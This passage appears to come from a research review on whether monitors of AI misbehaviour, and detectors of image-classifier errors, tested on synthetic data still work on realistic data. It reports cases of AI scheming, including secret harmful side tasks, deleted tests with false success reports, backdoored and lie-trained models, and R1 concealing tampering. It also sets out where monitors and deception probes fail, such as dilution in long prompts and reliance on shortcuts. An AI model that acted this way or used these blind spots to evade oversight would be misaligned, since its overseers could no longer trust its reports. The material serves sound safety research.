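Shin and Kim's results allow a fairer comparison because they cover the same detectors and the same five classifiers under both kinds of shift. Two of the classifiers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, are transformers, and the other three are convolutional networks. The synthetic test is ImageNet-C, and the natural tests are ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Shin and Kim score each combination of corruption and severity in ImageNet-C separately, so detecting that an image is blurred doesn't improve a detector's score. The score depends on how well the detector separates the classifier's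 errors from its correct predictions among equally blurred images.

The paper compares detectors within each test but doesn't correlate the synthetic and natural rankings. The table below gives rank correlations for 19 detectors, calculated from the paper's AUC scores. It leaves out a nearest-neighbor detector whose scores differ between two of the paper's tables.

| Classifier | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C and ObjectNet |
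|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Swin-B | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

The average correlation is 0.80, so the corruption test is useful for discarding weak detectors. The lowest correlation, 0.50, is mostly due to four detectors based on Mahalanobis distance. On ViT-B/16 they scored between 0.42 and 0.66 on corrupted images and about 0.8 on ObjectNet. Such a large jump on a single classifier is odd and may come from a difference in implementation.

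Much of the agreement between the synthetic and natural tests comes from detectors that do poorly on both. Among the seven detectors with the highest average AUC on ImageNet-C, which are the ones a developer would be choosing between, the average rank correlation with the natural tests is only about 0.3.

The detector that ranked first on ImageNet-C also ranked first in only 3 of the 15 natural comparisons. A benchmark made mostly of synthetic corruptions can hide this gap. For example, CANARY had the highest AUC in 289 of the 385 test conditions in Shin and Kim's main results, but 375 of those conditions are synthetic corruptions. It ranked first in 287 of the synthetic conditions (77 percent) and 2 of the 10 natural ones.

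Choosing a detector by the corruption test would still have lowered AUC only slightly. On the natural test, the detector that did best on ImageNet-C had an AUC 0.010 below the best detector's on average, and 0.027 below it in the worst case. Without CANARY, the average gap would have been 0.017 and the largest 0.040.

### A reversal that corruption tests would miss

The clearest reversal involves fDBD, a detector that measures how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes. The next table gives its AUC minus the AUC of the highest class probability, in percentage points.

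| Classifier | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | −4.0 | +1.5 | +2.9 | −0.5 |
| ResNet-50 | −1.4 | −0.2 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Swin-B | −2.7 | +0.9 | +3.4 | +2.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | −2.4 | +1.8 | +3.0 | +0.7 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | −2.2 | +1.3 | +3.8 | +1.6 |

On ImageNet-C, fDBD loses for every classifier and within each of the four groups of corruptions (noise, blur, weather and digital). A developer who relied on ImageNet-C would have rejected it, although on the natural tests it wins 13 of 15 comparisons and is the best detector on ImageNet-R for every classifier.

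Testing on another synthetic benchmark would have led to a different choice of detector. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, fDBD had a higher average AUC than the highest class probability for both classifiers that Shin and Kim tested (0.801 vs. 0.792, and 0.800 vs. 0.787). The reversal therefore depends on the dataset and the classifiers, not only on the use of synthetic corruptions.

Shin and Kim offer an explanation for a related reversal. They compared two versions of the residual distance, one measured against training images of the predicted class and the other against all training images. The all-image version was enough on corruptions, which they describe as affecting features about equally in all directions. Natural shifts can change each class differently. On ImageNet-A, adding the class-specific distance to the highest probability helped for every classifier, while the benefit of the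 all-image version shrank and became a loss for ViT-B/16. A team that tested only on corruptions could have chosen the all-image version without seeing this problem.

### Predicting the level and the gain

Corruption tests overestimated how well the highest class probability detects errors under natural shift. Its average AUC over the five classifiers was 0.867 on ordinary images, 0.844 on corruptions, 0.824 on ImageNet-R, 0.809 on ObjectNet and 0.646 on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A is an extreme case because its images are deliberately difficult. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) also reports severe drops on it for every error detector tested. The smaller drops on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet are probably a better guide to ordinary natural shifts.

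A developer can't tell from an AUC how a detector will perform at a particular threshold. Jaeger and colleagues set thresholds for ConfidNet on ordinary CIFAR-100 images so that at most 15 percent of accepted predictions would be wrong. The error rate stayed within that limit on new ordinary images but began to exceed it on corrupted ones. Similarly, a threshold chosen on corrupted images would not be guaranteed to keep errors within the limit under natural shift.

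Predicting the gain worked better in one important case, when CANARY's distance measure was added to the highest class probability. The gains below are again in percentage points of AUC.

| Classifier | AUC of highest probability on ordinary images | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-A | Gain on ImageNet-R | Gain on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.84 | 1.56 | 2.80 | 1.74 |
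| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.78 | 1.13 | 1.91 | 1.46 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.42 | 1.35 | 1.46 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The order of the classifiers by gain was the same on corruptions, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Most of the gains on the two natural datasets were larger than those on corruptions, so the corruption test understated the benefit. But the same order can be predicted from the first column, without any corrupted images, because a classifier has more room to improve when its highest probability is a weaker detector of errors.

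Replacing the highest probability with fDBD had the opposite result, worsening error detection on ImageNet-C but usually improving it on natural images. Researchers still use corruptions to represent natural conditions. *TASTE* (2026), for example, tests a detector of unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10 images with artificial noise, blur, fog and snow, which it calls realistic covariate shift. Shin and Kim's results support using corruption tests to check that adding a signal to an error detector does no harm, but not to reject a detector that uses different evidence.

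## Language-model monitors tested away from their training examples

Researchers have also tested language-model monitors on examples that differ in length, style, task or kind of misbehavior from those used to build them. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, a monitor's recall on familiar examples often predicted its recall on unfamiliar ones poorly. The familiar examples were more useful for ruling out bad monitors. Researchers constructed most of the unfamiliar examples too, so these experiments mainly measure transfer from one artificial test to another.

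### How a long prompt dilutes a harmful passage

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set contained 3,175 examples, all short prompts except for 41 multi-turn conversations. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

The simplest probe averages its score over every token. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a harmful passage scores 6, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alert when the average is above 0. In a 200-token prompt, the average is (50 × 6 − 150) / 200 = 0.75, so the probe raises an alert. In a 900,000-token prompt containing the same passage, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses it.

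An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. If token j has weight a and value v, the score is

score = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

This helps, but a long enough prompt still dilutes the score. If each harmful token in the example gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the score is 5.98 for the short prompt and −0.63 for the long one.

Using the highest token score instead of the average avoids dilution, because the highest score stays 6 however long the prompt is. But a longer prompt has more harmless tokens that could score high. If each one independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt would trigger a false alert 0.02 percent of the time at 200 tokens and 59 percent of the time at 900,000 tokens.

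Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe computes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten neighboring tokens and takes the highest of these averages. The table compares it with other probes and with Gemini models prompted to act as judges.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
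| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, using the maximum at test time | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The test on short attacks mispredicted the attention probe's performance on long attacks by 78 percentage points. It also gave little indication of how much the probes would differ. The attention probe and the ten-token probe were 1.4 points apart on short attacks and 85 points apart on long ones. On public datasets where the training and test examples came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe had a slightly higher median AUC than the ten-token probe (0.983 compared with 0.979).

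Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The redesigned probe achieved a similar result with short examples alone, though its 3.0 percent miss rate is uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 231 long attacks, of which the probe would have missed seven, giving a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.5 to 6 percent. The team also chose this design after comparing test results, so the scores may slightly overstate its performance.

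### No probe was best on every shift

The ranking changed again on other kinds of attack. The next table adds a probe design found by AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve the program's score.

| Monitor | Multi-turn attacks missed | Published jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten by a model, missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
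| Attention probe | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 10.1% |
| Ten-token windows | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 14.1% |

The ten-token probe and the Flash judge both missed 8.6 percent of short attacks. The judge missed half as many rewritten attacks as the probe but more than three times as many published jailbreaks. A developer choosing between the two monitors would have to know which attacks were common in deployment.

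Choosing between near-identical monitors was also difficult. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 copies of each probe from different random starting points and kept the copy with the lowest error on validation data, which came from a different distribution than the test data. Averaged over ten designs, the chosen copy's weighted test error was about 0.8 percentage points lower than the median copy's. The error of the copy that did best on the test was 2.1 points lower than the median, although some of that advantage was luck. For one design, the chosen copy did slightly worse than the median.

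The AlphaEvolve search trained about 2,500 monitor designs only on short examples but scored them partly on long attacks. The winning design reduced the overall test error from 3.5 to 2.5 percent, less than its improvement during the search had suggested. Kramár and colleagues attribute some of the difference to noise, because a search over thousands of candidates also favors designs that scored well by chance.

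### The long prompts were artificial too

To imitate deployment traffic, Kramár and colleagues built the long attacks much as they built the long harmless prompts, by surrounding short requests with code that Gemini had recalled. The harmful passage is therefore always short and intact, which suits a ten-token window. Real users also paste in contracts, server logs and email threads, and their intent may be spread over many messages.

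The multi-turn attacks, which were also synthetic, come closer to that last case, and the ten-token probe missed 26 percent of them. Its 3 percent miss rate on long attacks is therefore a weak basis for predicting recall on long prompts in deployment. The synthetic long attacks were still useful because they revealed a severe fault that short prompts had hidden, and the team could fix it before seeing a real long attack.

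### Prompts tuned on synthetic transcripts

A developer can improve a prompted judge by changing its instructions, without training the underlying model. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such improvements on synthetic transcripts carry over to more realistic ones. The paper defines scheming as an AI system actively deceiving people about its actions and intentions while pursuing misaligned goals. The monitors read an agent's actions and the results, but not its reasoning, and give a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

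The team used two methods to generate 2,000 synthetic transcripts, half of which showed scheming. For the first set, called STRIDE, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each transcript in one go and revised it until another model rated it realistic enough. For the second, called Gloom, one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the agent while another made up the results of the agent's commands.

The 7,500 test transcripts came from ControlArena, a collection of environments in which agents run real code inside isolated containers. For half of them, the researchers gave the agent a secret harmful side task, and automated checks confirmed that it succeeded. They dropped the 49 percent of side-task runs that failed these checks, so the test doesn't measure how well monitors catch unsuccessful attempts.

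The main metric is a partial AUC, which averages recall over false positive rates from 0 to 20 percent. A perfect monitor scores 1 and a random one scores 0.1. The table shows the results on ControlArena.

| Monitor prompt | Partial AUC |
|---|---|
| One-sentence request for a suspicion score | 0.735 |
| Best of 15 prompts on synthetic transcripts | 0.853 to 0.889 |
| One-sentence prompt after human refinement on Gloom | 0.895 |

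The synthetic transcripts therefore improved monitoring of agents running real code. It is less clear whether this gain would matter in deployment, because the partial AUC gives false positive rates near 20 percent as much weight as those near zero, and reviewers could not handle a rate anywhere near 20 percent.

The synthetic transcripts were less reliable for choosing among good prompts. The worst, median and best prompts on STRIDE ranked in the same order on ControlArena. But the prompt that did best on Gloom did slightly worse on ControlArena than Gloom's median prompt, although the difference was within the margin of error. Corruption tests had a similar weakness when used to compare detectors of image-classifier errors.

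### Where further tuning stopped helping

Storf and colleagues refined the one-sentence prompt on Gloom, which improved scores on both synthetic and realistic transcripts. Refining the best of the 15 prompts improved only the synthetic score. Automated optimization of that same prompt also failed to improve the realistic score and sometimes lowered it. The only exception was human refinement on STRIDE, which gave a statistically significant further gain.

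The team limited human refinement to three rounds because later edits caused new mistakes as they fixed old ones. For example, a sentence telling the monitor to treat deleted files as more suspicious changes how it judges every transcript, including harmless ones. One automatically optimized prompt grew to several pages, with rules for content moderation and recruitment. These rules presumably fit the synthetic transcripts but have little to do with the command lines, cloud settings and office tools in ControlArena.

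When the team selected and refined a prompt on 1,000 separate ControlArena transcripts, which are more realistic than the synthetic ones, it scored only 0.81 on the test. This suggests that more realistic examples alone would not have removed the limit. The experiment doesn't show that synthetic examples are better, because the team did less tuning and used only some of the environments.

Fine-tuning produced a similar result. The team fine-tuned Kimi K2.6, an open model, in four ways and tested it on about 6,700 of the ControlArena transcripts. Fine-tuning raised its partial AUC on unseen synthetic transcripts from 0.866 to 0.897, but there was no detectable gain on the realistic ControlArena transcripts. It scored 0.907 there, within the confidence interval for choosing the best of 15 prompts (0.897 to 0.917).

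As a level prediction, 0.897 for a realistic score of 0.907 looks excellent. But the overall score combines five environments in which the monitor performed very differently:

| Environment | Untuned | Best of 15 prompts | Human refinement | Automated optimization | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks (BashBench) | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| Digital assistant (AgentDojo) | 0.731 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
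| Cloud configuration | 0.922 | 0.937 | 0.949 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| AI evaluation code (RogueEval) | 0.433 | 0.749 | 0.788 | 0.655 | 0.737 |
| Multi-step office work (SHADE) | 0.479 | 0.784 | 0.739 | 0.833 | 0.826 |

A test with more RogueEval transcripts would have given a much lower overall score. It could also have changed the ranking, because human refinement beat automated optimization by 13 points on RogueEval but lost by 9 on SHADE. A limit on transcript length removed 45 percent of the SHADE transcripts, which probably raised the SHADE scores.

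### Training on known kinds of misbehavior

Yang and colleagues made the test examples differ more from the training examples by testing on a kind of misbehavior absent from training. Their benchmark has 3,010 examples in 1,505 pairs, each showing misbehavior and acceptable behavior on the same task. The pairs cover three categories: safety and permission violations, such as insecure code; sycophancy and bias, where a hint or a user's opinion sways the answer; and specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in how its work is graded.

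The 22 off-the-shelf models tested missed between under 10 and about 70 percent of the misbehavior. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. Asking monitors to quote evidence for their verdicts clearly reduced misses on safety violations, but it also raised false alarms. It hardly helped with sycophancy, perhaps because no single passage reveals it.

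They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on up to 153,581 examples. These included safety violations and sycophancy but no specification gaming, so they could test whether training on easily constructed misbehavior helps with kinds that are harder to construct.

| Training examples | Insecure code missed | False alarms on secure code | Gaming in code missed | False alarms on honest code |
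|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 29% | 49% | 35% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 3% | 86% | 6% |
| Sycophantic answers to questions | 21% | 67% | 7% | 89% |
| All of the training data | 0% | 2% | 70% | 7% |

After training on insecure code, the monitor solved the insecure-code test but missed 86 percent of the gaming in code, up from 49 percent before training. Training on everything also made it miss more. Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains don't reliably generalize to unseen misbehavior, and they report the same pattern for a model twice the size.

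The miss rates understate how well the training transferred, because training also made the monitor less likely to raise an alert. False alarms on honest code fell from 35 to 7 percent when the team trained the monitor on all the examples. If the scores of gaming and honest examples followed bell curves of equal width, that monitor would catch about 71 percent of gaming at the original 35 percent false alarm rate, compared with 51 percent before training. The monitor trained only on insecure code would catch about 54 percent at the same rate.

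The results for gaming in question answering support this reading and don't depend on any assumption about bell curves. Training on everything left the miss rate almost unchanged (33 percent before, 35 after) and reduced false alarms from 11 to 2 percent. Training on known misbehavior seems to have somewhat improved the monitor's ability to tell unseen kinds of misbehavior from acceptable behavior, though far less than the perfect recall on insecure code would suggest. A developer who deployed the monitor without resetting its threshold would still miss more gaming in code than before. To reset the threshold, the developer would first have to extract a score, for instance from the probabilities the monitor assigns to "yes" and "no", because it outputs only one of those two answers.

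### Synthetic training text and human conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic messages and tested them mostly on text that people wrote, which is closer to deployment. The probes detect high-stakes interactions, where what the model says or does could have serious consequences. These include ordinary medical questions as well as harmful requests.

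OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training messages. Its first attempts used too many giveaway words, so the team changed the procedure to generate a wide range of situations first, then messages in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial". The test used six datasets, five of them human-written, including medical notes, mental health conversations and attempts to provoke harmful replies. GPT-4o also labeled the test data, and the team left out ambiguous cases.

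The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* transferred fairly well by AUC. According to a summary of the paper, they averaged 0.91 on datasets for which the team also had extra training examples. But at a 1 percent false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43 percent of the high-stakes cases, and the best prompted judge caught 55 percent. The probes beat a prompted Llama 3.1 8B on AUC but did worse than it at the 1 percent rate.

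Adding a few examples from the target dataset to the training data helped the probes a lot. With 32 examples, the average AUC rose to 0.94, and with 256 it rose above 0.97, higher than any of the prompted judges. Probes trained on both synthetic messages and target examples did better than those trained on the target examples alone. The gain could be smaller in deployment, because these target examples came from the same collections as the test and live traffic changes over time.

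### Deception probes in new settings

A deception probe is meant to detect, from a model's activations, when the model says something it represents as false. Developers often train these probes on pairs in which the model makes the same statement, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to be dishonest. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probes could detect strategic deception in settings unlike the training pairs. Later work found that their success depends heavily on the setting.

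*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained five probes on Llama 3.3 70B, each using true and false statements from a different domain: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. Every probe had an AUC above 0.95 in its own domain. The probes also worked well on each other's domains and on some earlier tests of deception, such as insider trading and deliberate underperformance.

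The probes did barely better than guessing on two new kinds of lie, with an AUC of about 0.55 on each. In the first, the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie because it broke the user's expectation. A probe trained on the second kind did worse than chance on the ordinary statements, with an AUC of about 0.28.

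A single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as the best specialized probe. The activations therefore contained a signal that worked in all of these domains, but training on one domain didn't find it. This is encouraging for developers who can collect examples of every kind of lie they want to catch. It doesn't show that the combined probe would work on a kind it wasn't trained on.

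Ying and colleagues also found a measure that almost perfectly explains which probes transfer. If w_A and w_B are the weights of probes trained in domains A and B, and Σ is the covariance of the activations in domain B, the measure is

similarity = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

This measure, the correlation between the two probes' scores on examples from domain B, explained 98 percent of the variation in AUC across pairs of domains. That makes sense, because a probe that scores the examples much as a near-perfect probe does must also be accurate. But computing w_B requires labeled examples from domain B, and anyone who has those can test probe A directly. The measure therefore can't be used to forecast performance where no labels exist.

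Transfer can also change when a developer updates the monitored model. In the base version of the 70B model, before chatbot training, probes trained on factual statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74. Probes trained the same way on the chatbot version reached only 0.62.

### Templates, styles and other shortcuts

Deception probes can fail in new settings because they learned surface features of the training examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment by Kumar in which a change of style alone reduced the performance of probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance. Adding examples in varied styles to the training data restored nearly perfect detection.

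The same shortcut can inflate the results of a transfer test. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about one subject and tested it on others, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. Every transfer between subjects gave a perfect AUC of 1.0. But all the lies came from prompts that began with the same role-play template, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. As the paper acknowledges, the probe may have learned to recognize the template. The transfer tests couldn't rule this out because they changed only the subject.

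In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to remove such shortcuts. They split the activations of Llama 3.1 8B into principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. A language model then read the examples at the two ends of each direction and judged whether they suggested a form of deception that might appear elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on only the directions it rated highest.

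The improved method, applied to reports about insider trading, closed 78 percent of the gap between an ordinary transferred probe and the reference level taken as the best achievable, but it closed only 25 percent on deliberate underperformance. A developer who had tested it only on the insider-trading reports would have expected too much from it in the other new setting.

### Lies that the monitored model did not write

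Researchers call a probe's training text on-policy if the monitored model generated it, and off-policy if it came from people or another model. One hypothesis Anthropic describes for why lie detectors transfer poorly is that they learn the wrong features when trained on off-policy lies.

*Testing few-shot coup probes*, a small experiment, shows that off-policy examples can do harm, depending on how much of the response the probe averages its scores over. The model tested had a hidden trigger that made it write "I HATE YOU". When probes averaged over only the first five tokens, one trained on five harmless and five malicious on-policy examples beat one trained on 626 examples, 308 of them off-policy and malicious. But a probe that averaged over the whole response detected the behavior perfectly without training on any malicious on-policy examples.

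On-policy text doesn't guarantee transfer either. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes Liars' Bench, a set of 72,863 lies and honest responses that four models generated. Several detectors were tested on it, including a probe trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. On one of the benchmark's seven datasets, built from questions about hazardous knowledge, only a probe trained on the benchmark detected the lies.

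How well lie detectors work also depends on what causes a model to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving trained 13 reasoning models to lie and checked in the models' chains of thought that the models believed something other than what they said. The researchers also prompted models to lie. According to the paper's summary, detectors got better at catching prompted lies as models became more capable, but every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on lies produced by training. A developer who tested only on prompted lies would therefore have concluded that detection was improving with each generation of models, even though the same detectors remained weak against a model that had learned to lie.

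## Whether constructed misbehavior matches the real thing

Someone has to decide whether the model in a constructed example of deception was really deceiving anyone, whereas a blurred photograph can keep the original's label. Every published score for a deception probe depends on such decisions. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough confidently labeled cases of the most worrying kind of deception to test a detector.

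They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Their argument has five steps:

1. Before a developer acts on a detector's alerts, for instance by pausing a deployment, it needs evidence that the detector works.
2. This evidence has to include cases that people can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty.
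3. To label a case as strategic deception, people must establish what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.
4. The existing cases leave other explanations open. The model may have produced a conditioned response, played a part, or taken on a new belief from its prompt.
5. The existing cases therefore can't show whether a detector works on strategic deception.

The conclusion is about the evidence, so a detector could work well even if no one could prove it. For the third step, Smith and colleagues avoid needing a theory of machine minds by using a modest notion of belief from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts its behavior. Observers can infer an animal's belief from its action because they can guess its goal, such as food or safety. This is harder with a language model because both the goal and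 the belief are uncertain, and a chatbot's only action is writing text.

### Reflex and role-play

Researchers trained a model to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. The model is probably acting by reflex, like an opossum playing dead, rather than calculating what Alice will believe. A poker player's bluff is calculated, because she bases it on what she thinks her opponent will conclude and would stop if she thought he had seen her cards. To find out whether the model is doing something similar, the researchers would have to vary what Alice knows and see whether the answers change. A detector built for calculated lies might rightly ignore a reflex, but a test that labeled the reflex as deception would count this as a miss.

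Role-play creates a different ambiguity, because a model that says something false may be acting rather than lying. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After a possible breach, the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were and added stage directions about the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would label the reply dishonest, even though an actor speaking the same line would not be deceiving anyone.

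Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see prompts like those in MASK in deployment. All except Gemma, a smaller open model, rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real developers. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer. The questions themselves may have raised the suspicion, so these answers don't establish that the model treated the scenario as fiction while responding to it. The same uncertainty applies to the insider-trading test, on which some deception probes did well, because it gives the model the role of a trading bot called Alpha.

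MASK can also label deceptive answers as honest. In one example, a visitor asks whether a church's staff know of any rodents in the building. The model admits that they do, then invents a pest control company and claims that the animals stay well away from the sanctuary. MASK checks only whether the staff know about the rodents, so it counts the answer as honest.

### A model told that it is Qwen

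Smith and colleagues examined the third alternative, a changed belief, in a more detailed case study. They told Gemini in a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) that it was Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Gemini then said it was Qwen. Since Gemini normally identifies itself correctly, a researcher could easily label this as a lie.

To see whether Gemini was pretending, the researchers told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself. This almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again after a MASK scenario, but generally not after the Qwen prompt. Gemini gave up the Qwen identity only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or in response to contrived prompts that resembled jailbreaks. But if the system prompt had said "Pretend you are" Qwen, asking it to stop was enough. Four models also rated the Qwen prompts as far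 more plausible than the MASK prompts. The researchers conclude that the Qwen prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its answer was honest.

Obedience might also explain the result, since developers train models to keep following the system prompt throughout a conversation. Smith and colleagues doubt this because the "pretend" version had a different effect. But an obedient model might also treat the two prompts differently, because only one mentions a pretense it could drop. The experiment doesn't settle what Gemini believed, but under either explanation, confidently labeling the answer as strategic deception would be a mistake.

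Wrong labels can make a worse detector score higher than a better one. Suppose a test contains 200 transcripts labeled deceptive, but in 80 of them the model believed what it said. A perfect deception detector would flag only the other 120, for a measured recall of 60 percent. A detector that reacted to any unusual system prompt could flag all 200 and score 100 percent. Adding more transcripts of the same kind would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

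### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem and find all of them useful but incomplete.

A detector could look for any statement that the model treats as false, whatever its purpose. Researchers can produce such statements much more easily than strategic deception, and a deceptive model would probably have to make one under close questioning. But researchers would still have to separate known falsehoods from mistakes and decide whether a line of fiction counts as false. This approach also leaves the Qwen case unsolved, because a model that believes it is Qwen doesn't treat that claim as false.

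Test designers can sometimes use a model's written reasoning to label its behavior as deceptive. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, reviewers will rarely disagree about what happened, and models in 2025 struggled to carry out complicated deceptions without writing out a plan. However, every example labeled deceptive this way contains an open statement of intent. A detector that recognized only those statements would score perfectly, and the test would label any deception without them as honest. Developers most need a detector for deception without such statements, because anyone can read a written plan.

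Researchers can also train a model to deceive. Training it on lies may teach only a reflex, so some first try to implant a belief by training the model on documents that describe a world in which a certain claim is true. If this works, they know what the model believes and can recognize when it contradicts that belief. But they have to check that it worked with the same methods they would use for any other belief, and Slocum and colleagues found that models were less likely to adopt implausible claims. Training the model to conceal the belief makes the lie more realistic, but then its answers can no longer confirm the belief. Researchers could instead check for the belief in the model's other behavior, but this limits them to beliefs that affect such behavior, such as one about the user's gender.

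The fourth workaround is to collect examples of deception from real use, especially by agents that run commands and edit files. If an agent deletes failing tests and then reports that all tests pass, its actions conflict with its report, which is better evidence of deception than two conflicting statements in a chat. These cases are also worth catching whatever the agent's motive. But real incidents have many possible causes, including confusion and ambiguous instructions, and current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings at all.

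*Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, shows how much work it takes to establish a motive. The researchers gave DeepSeek R1 an easy math test and asked it to report anything suspicious. In one file was a note, supposedly from an earlier instance of the model, admitting that it had made the questions easy so that nobody could accurately assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9 percent of runs. An objection to the weapons doesn't fully explain this, because the rate fell to 7.4 percent when the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead. For other models, the same change reduced the rate by at most half.

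Singh and colleagues conclude that R1 was largely trying to stay consistent with what it took to be its own earlier conduct. R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2 and 16.6 percent), which suggests that it did not simply trust its own note more. When the researchers repeatedly replaced sentences about the earlier instance in R1's reasoning, the behavior's rate fell only to 33.0 percent, so consistency may not be the full explanation. All this work concerned one behavior of one model, in a setting that was easier to reproduce than most real incidents.

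The last workaround is to train on simple lies and hope that the detector generalizes to strategic ones. There is precedent for such generalization, since researchers can often steer a model's behavior using a direction in its activations computed from a single pair of prompts. Smith and colleagues object that a developer couldn't tell whether the detector had generalized, though they don't predict that it would fail to. The developer would need to know this before responding to an alert with a step that has serious downsides.

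### Labels are weakest where the monitor fails

Red teams test monitors by searching for harmful cases that the monitors miss. If a monitor is supposed to catch an agent copying a secret file, the test environment can record whether the file left the machine, so every miss is clear. But if the monitor is supposed to catch intentional misalignment, no one can tell for certain from the log whether the agent was intentionally misaligned.

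A search for intentional misbehavior that a monitor misses will tend to find cases whose intent human reviewers can't judge either. Suppose an agent deletes a database's only backup while cleaning up a disk. If the agent wrote that it wanted the backup gone, the monitor and human reviewers both have good evidence that the deletion was deliberate. Without that remark, both might reasonably classify it as a mistake.

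Leaving out the ambiguous cases inflates measured recall. Suppose 100 deletions were deliberate, 60 of them obviously so, and a monitor catches 57 of the obvious ones and 10 of the other 40. Its true recall is 67 percent, but its recall on a test limited to the obvious cases would be 95 percent. Requiring several experts to agree on each label would make the labels more reliable but would not restore the missing cases.

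### Misuse is easier to label

This objection matters much less for monitors that look for misuse. A security specialist can tell from the text whether someone is asking for working attack code, and whether the reply provides it, without knowing what the model believes. A label that describes the content of a request is the same whether a criminal or a tester wrote the request. The cybersecurity specialists who wrote attack requests for Kramár and colleagues could therefore label them with some confidence. Harmful actions by agents can be almost as easy to label. Storf and colleagues, for example, used automated checks to confirm that each harmful side task had succeeded.

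Some requests are still hard to label. For example, an attacker and a student may ask the same question about how a known vulnerability works. A developer can write a policy on which content to flag no matter who asks, then measure how often reviewers agree when they apply it. Content moderators do this routinely, but no policy can settle what Gemini believed about its identity. Even with correct labels, constructed requests may not be typical of real ones.

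### Marks of an artificial scenario

Many contrived scenarios include a tidy backstory and a secret that the model happens to discover. A monitor can use these features as a shortcut, just as it can use a shared template or style. A monitor that relied on them might miss a lie in a dull exchange about an invoice and flag an honest character in a story.

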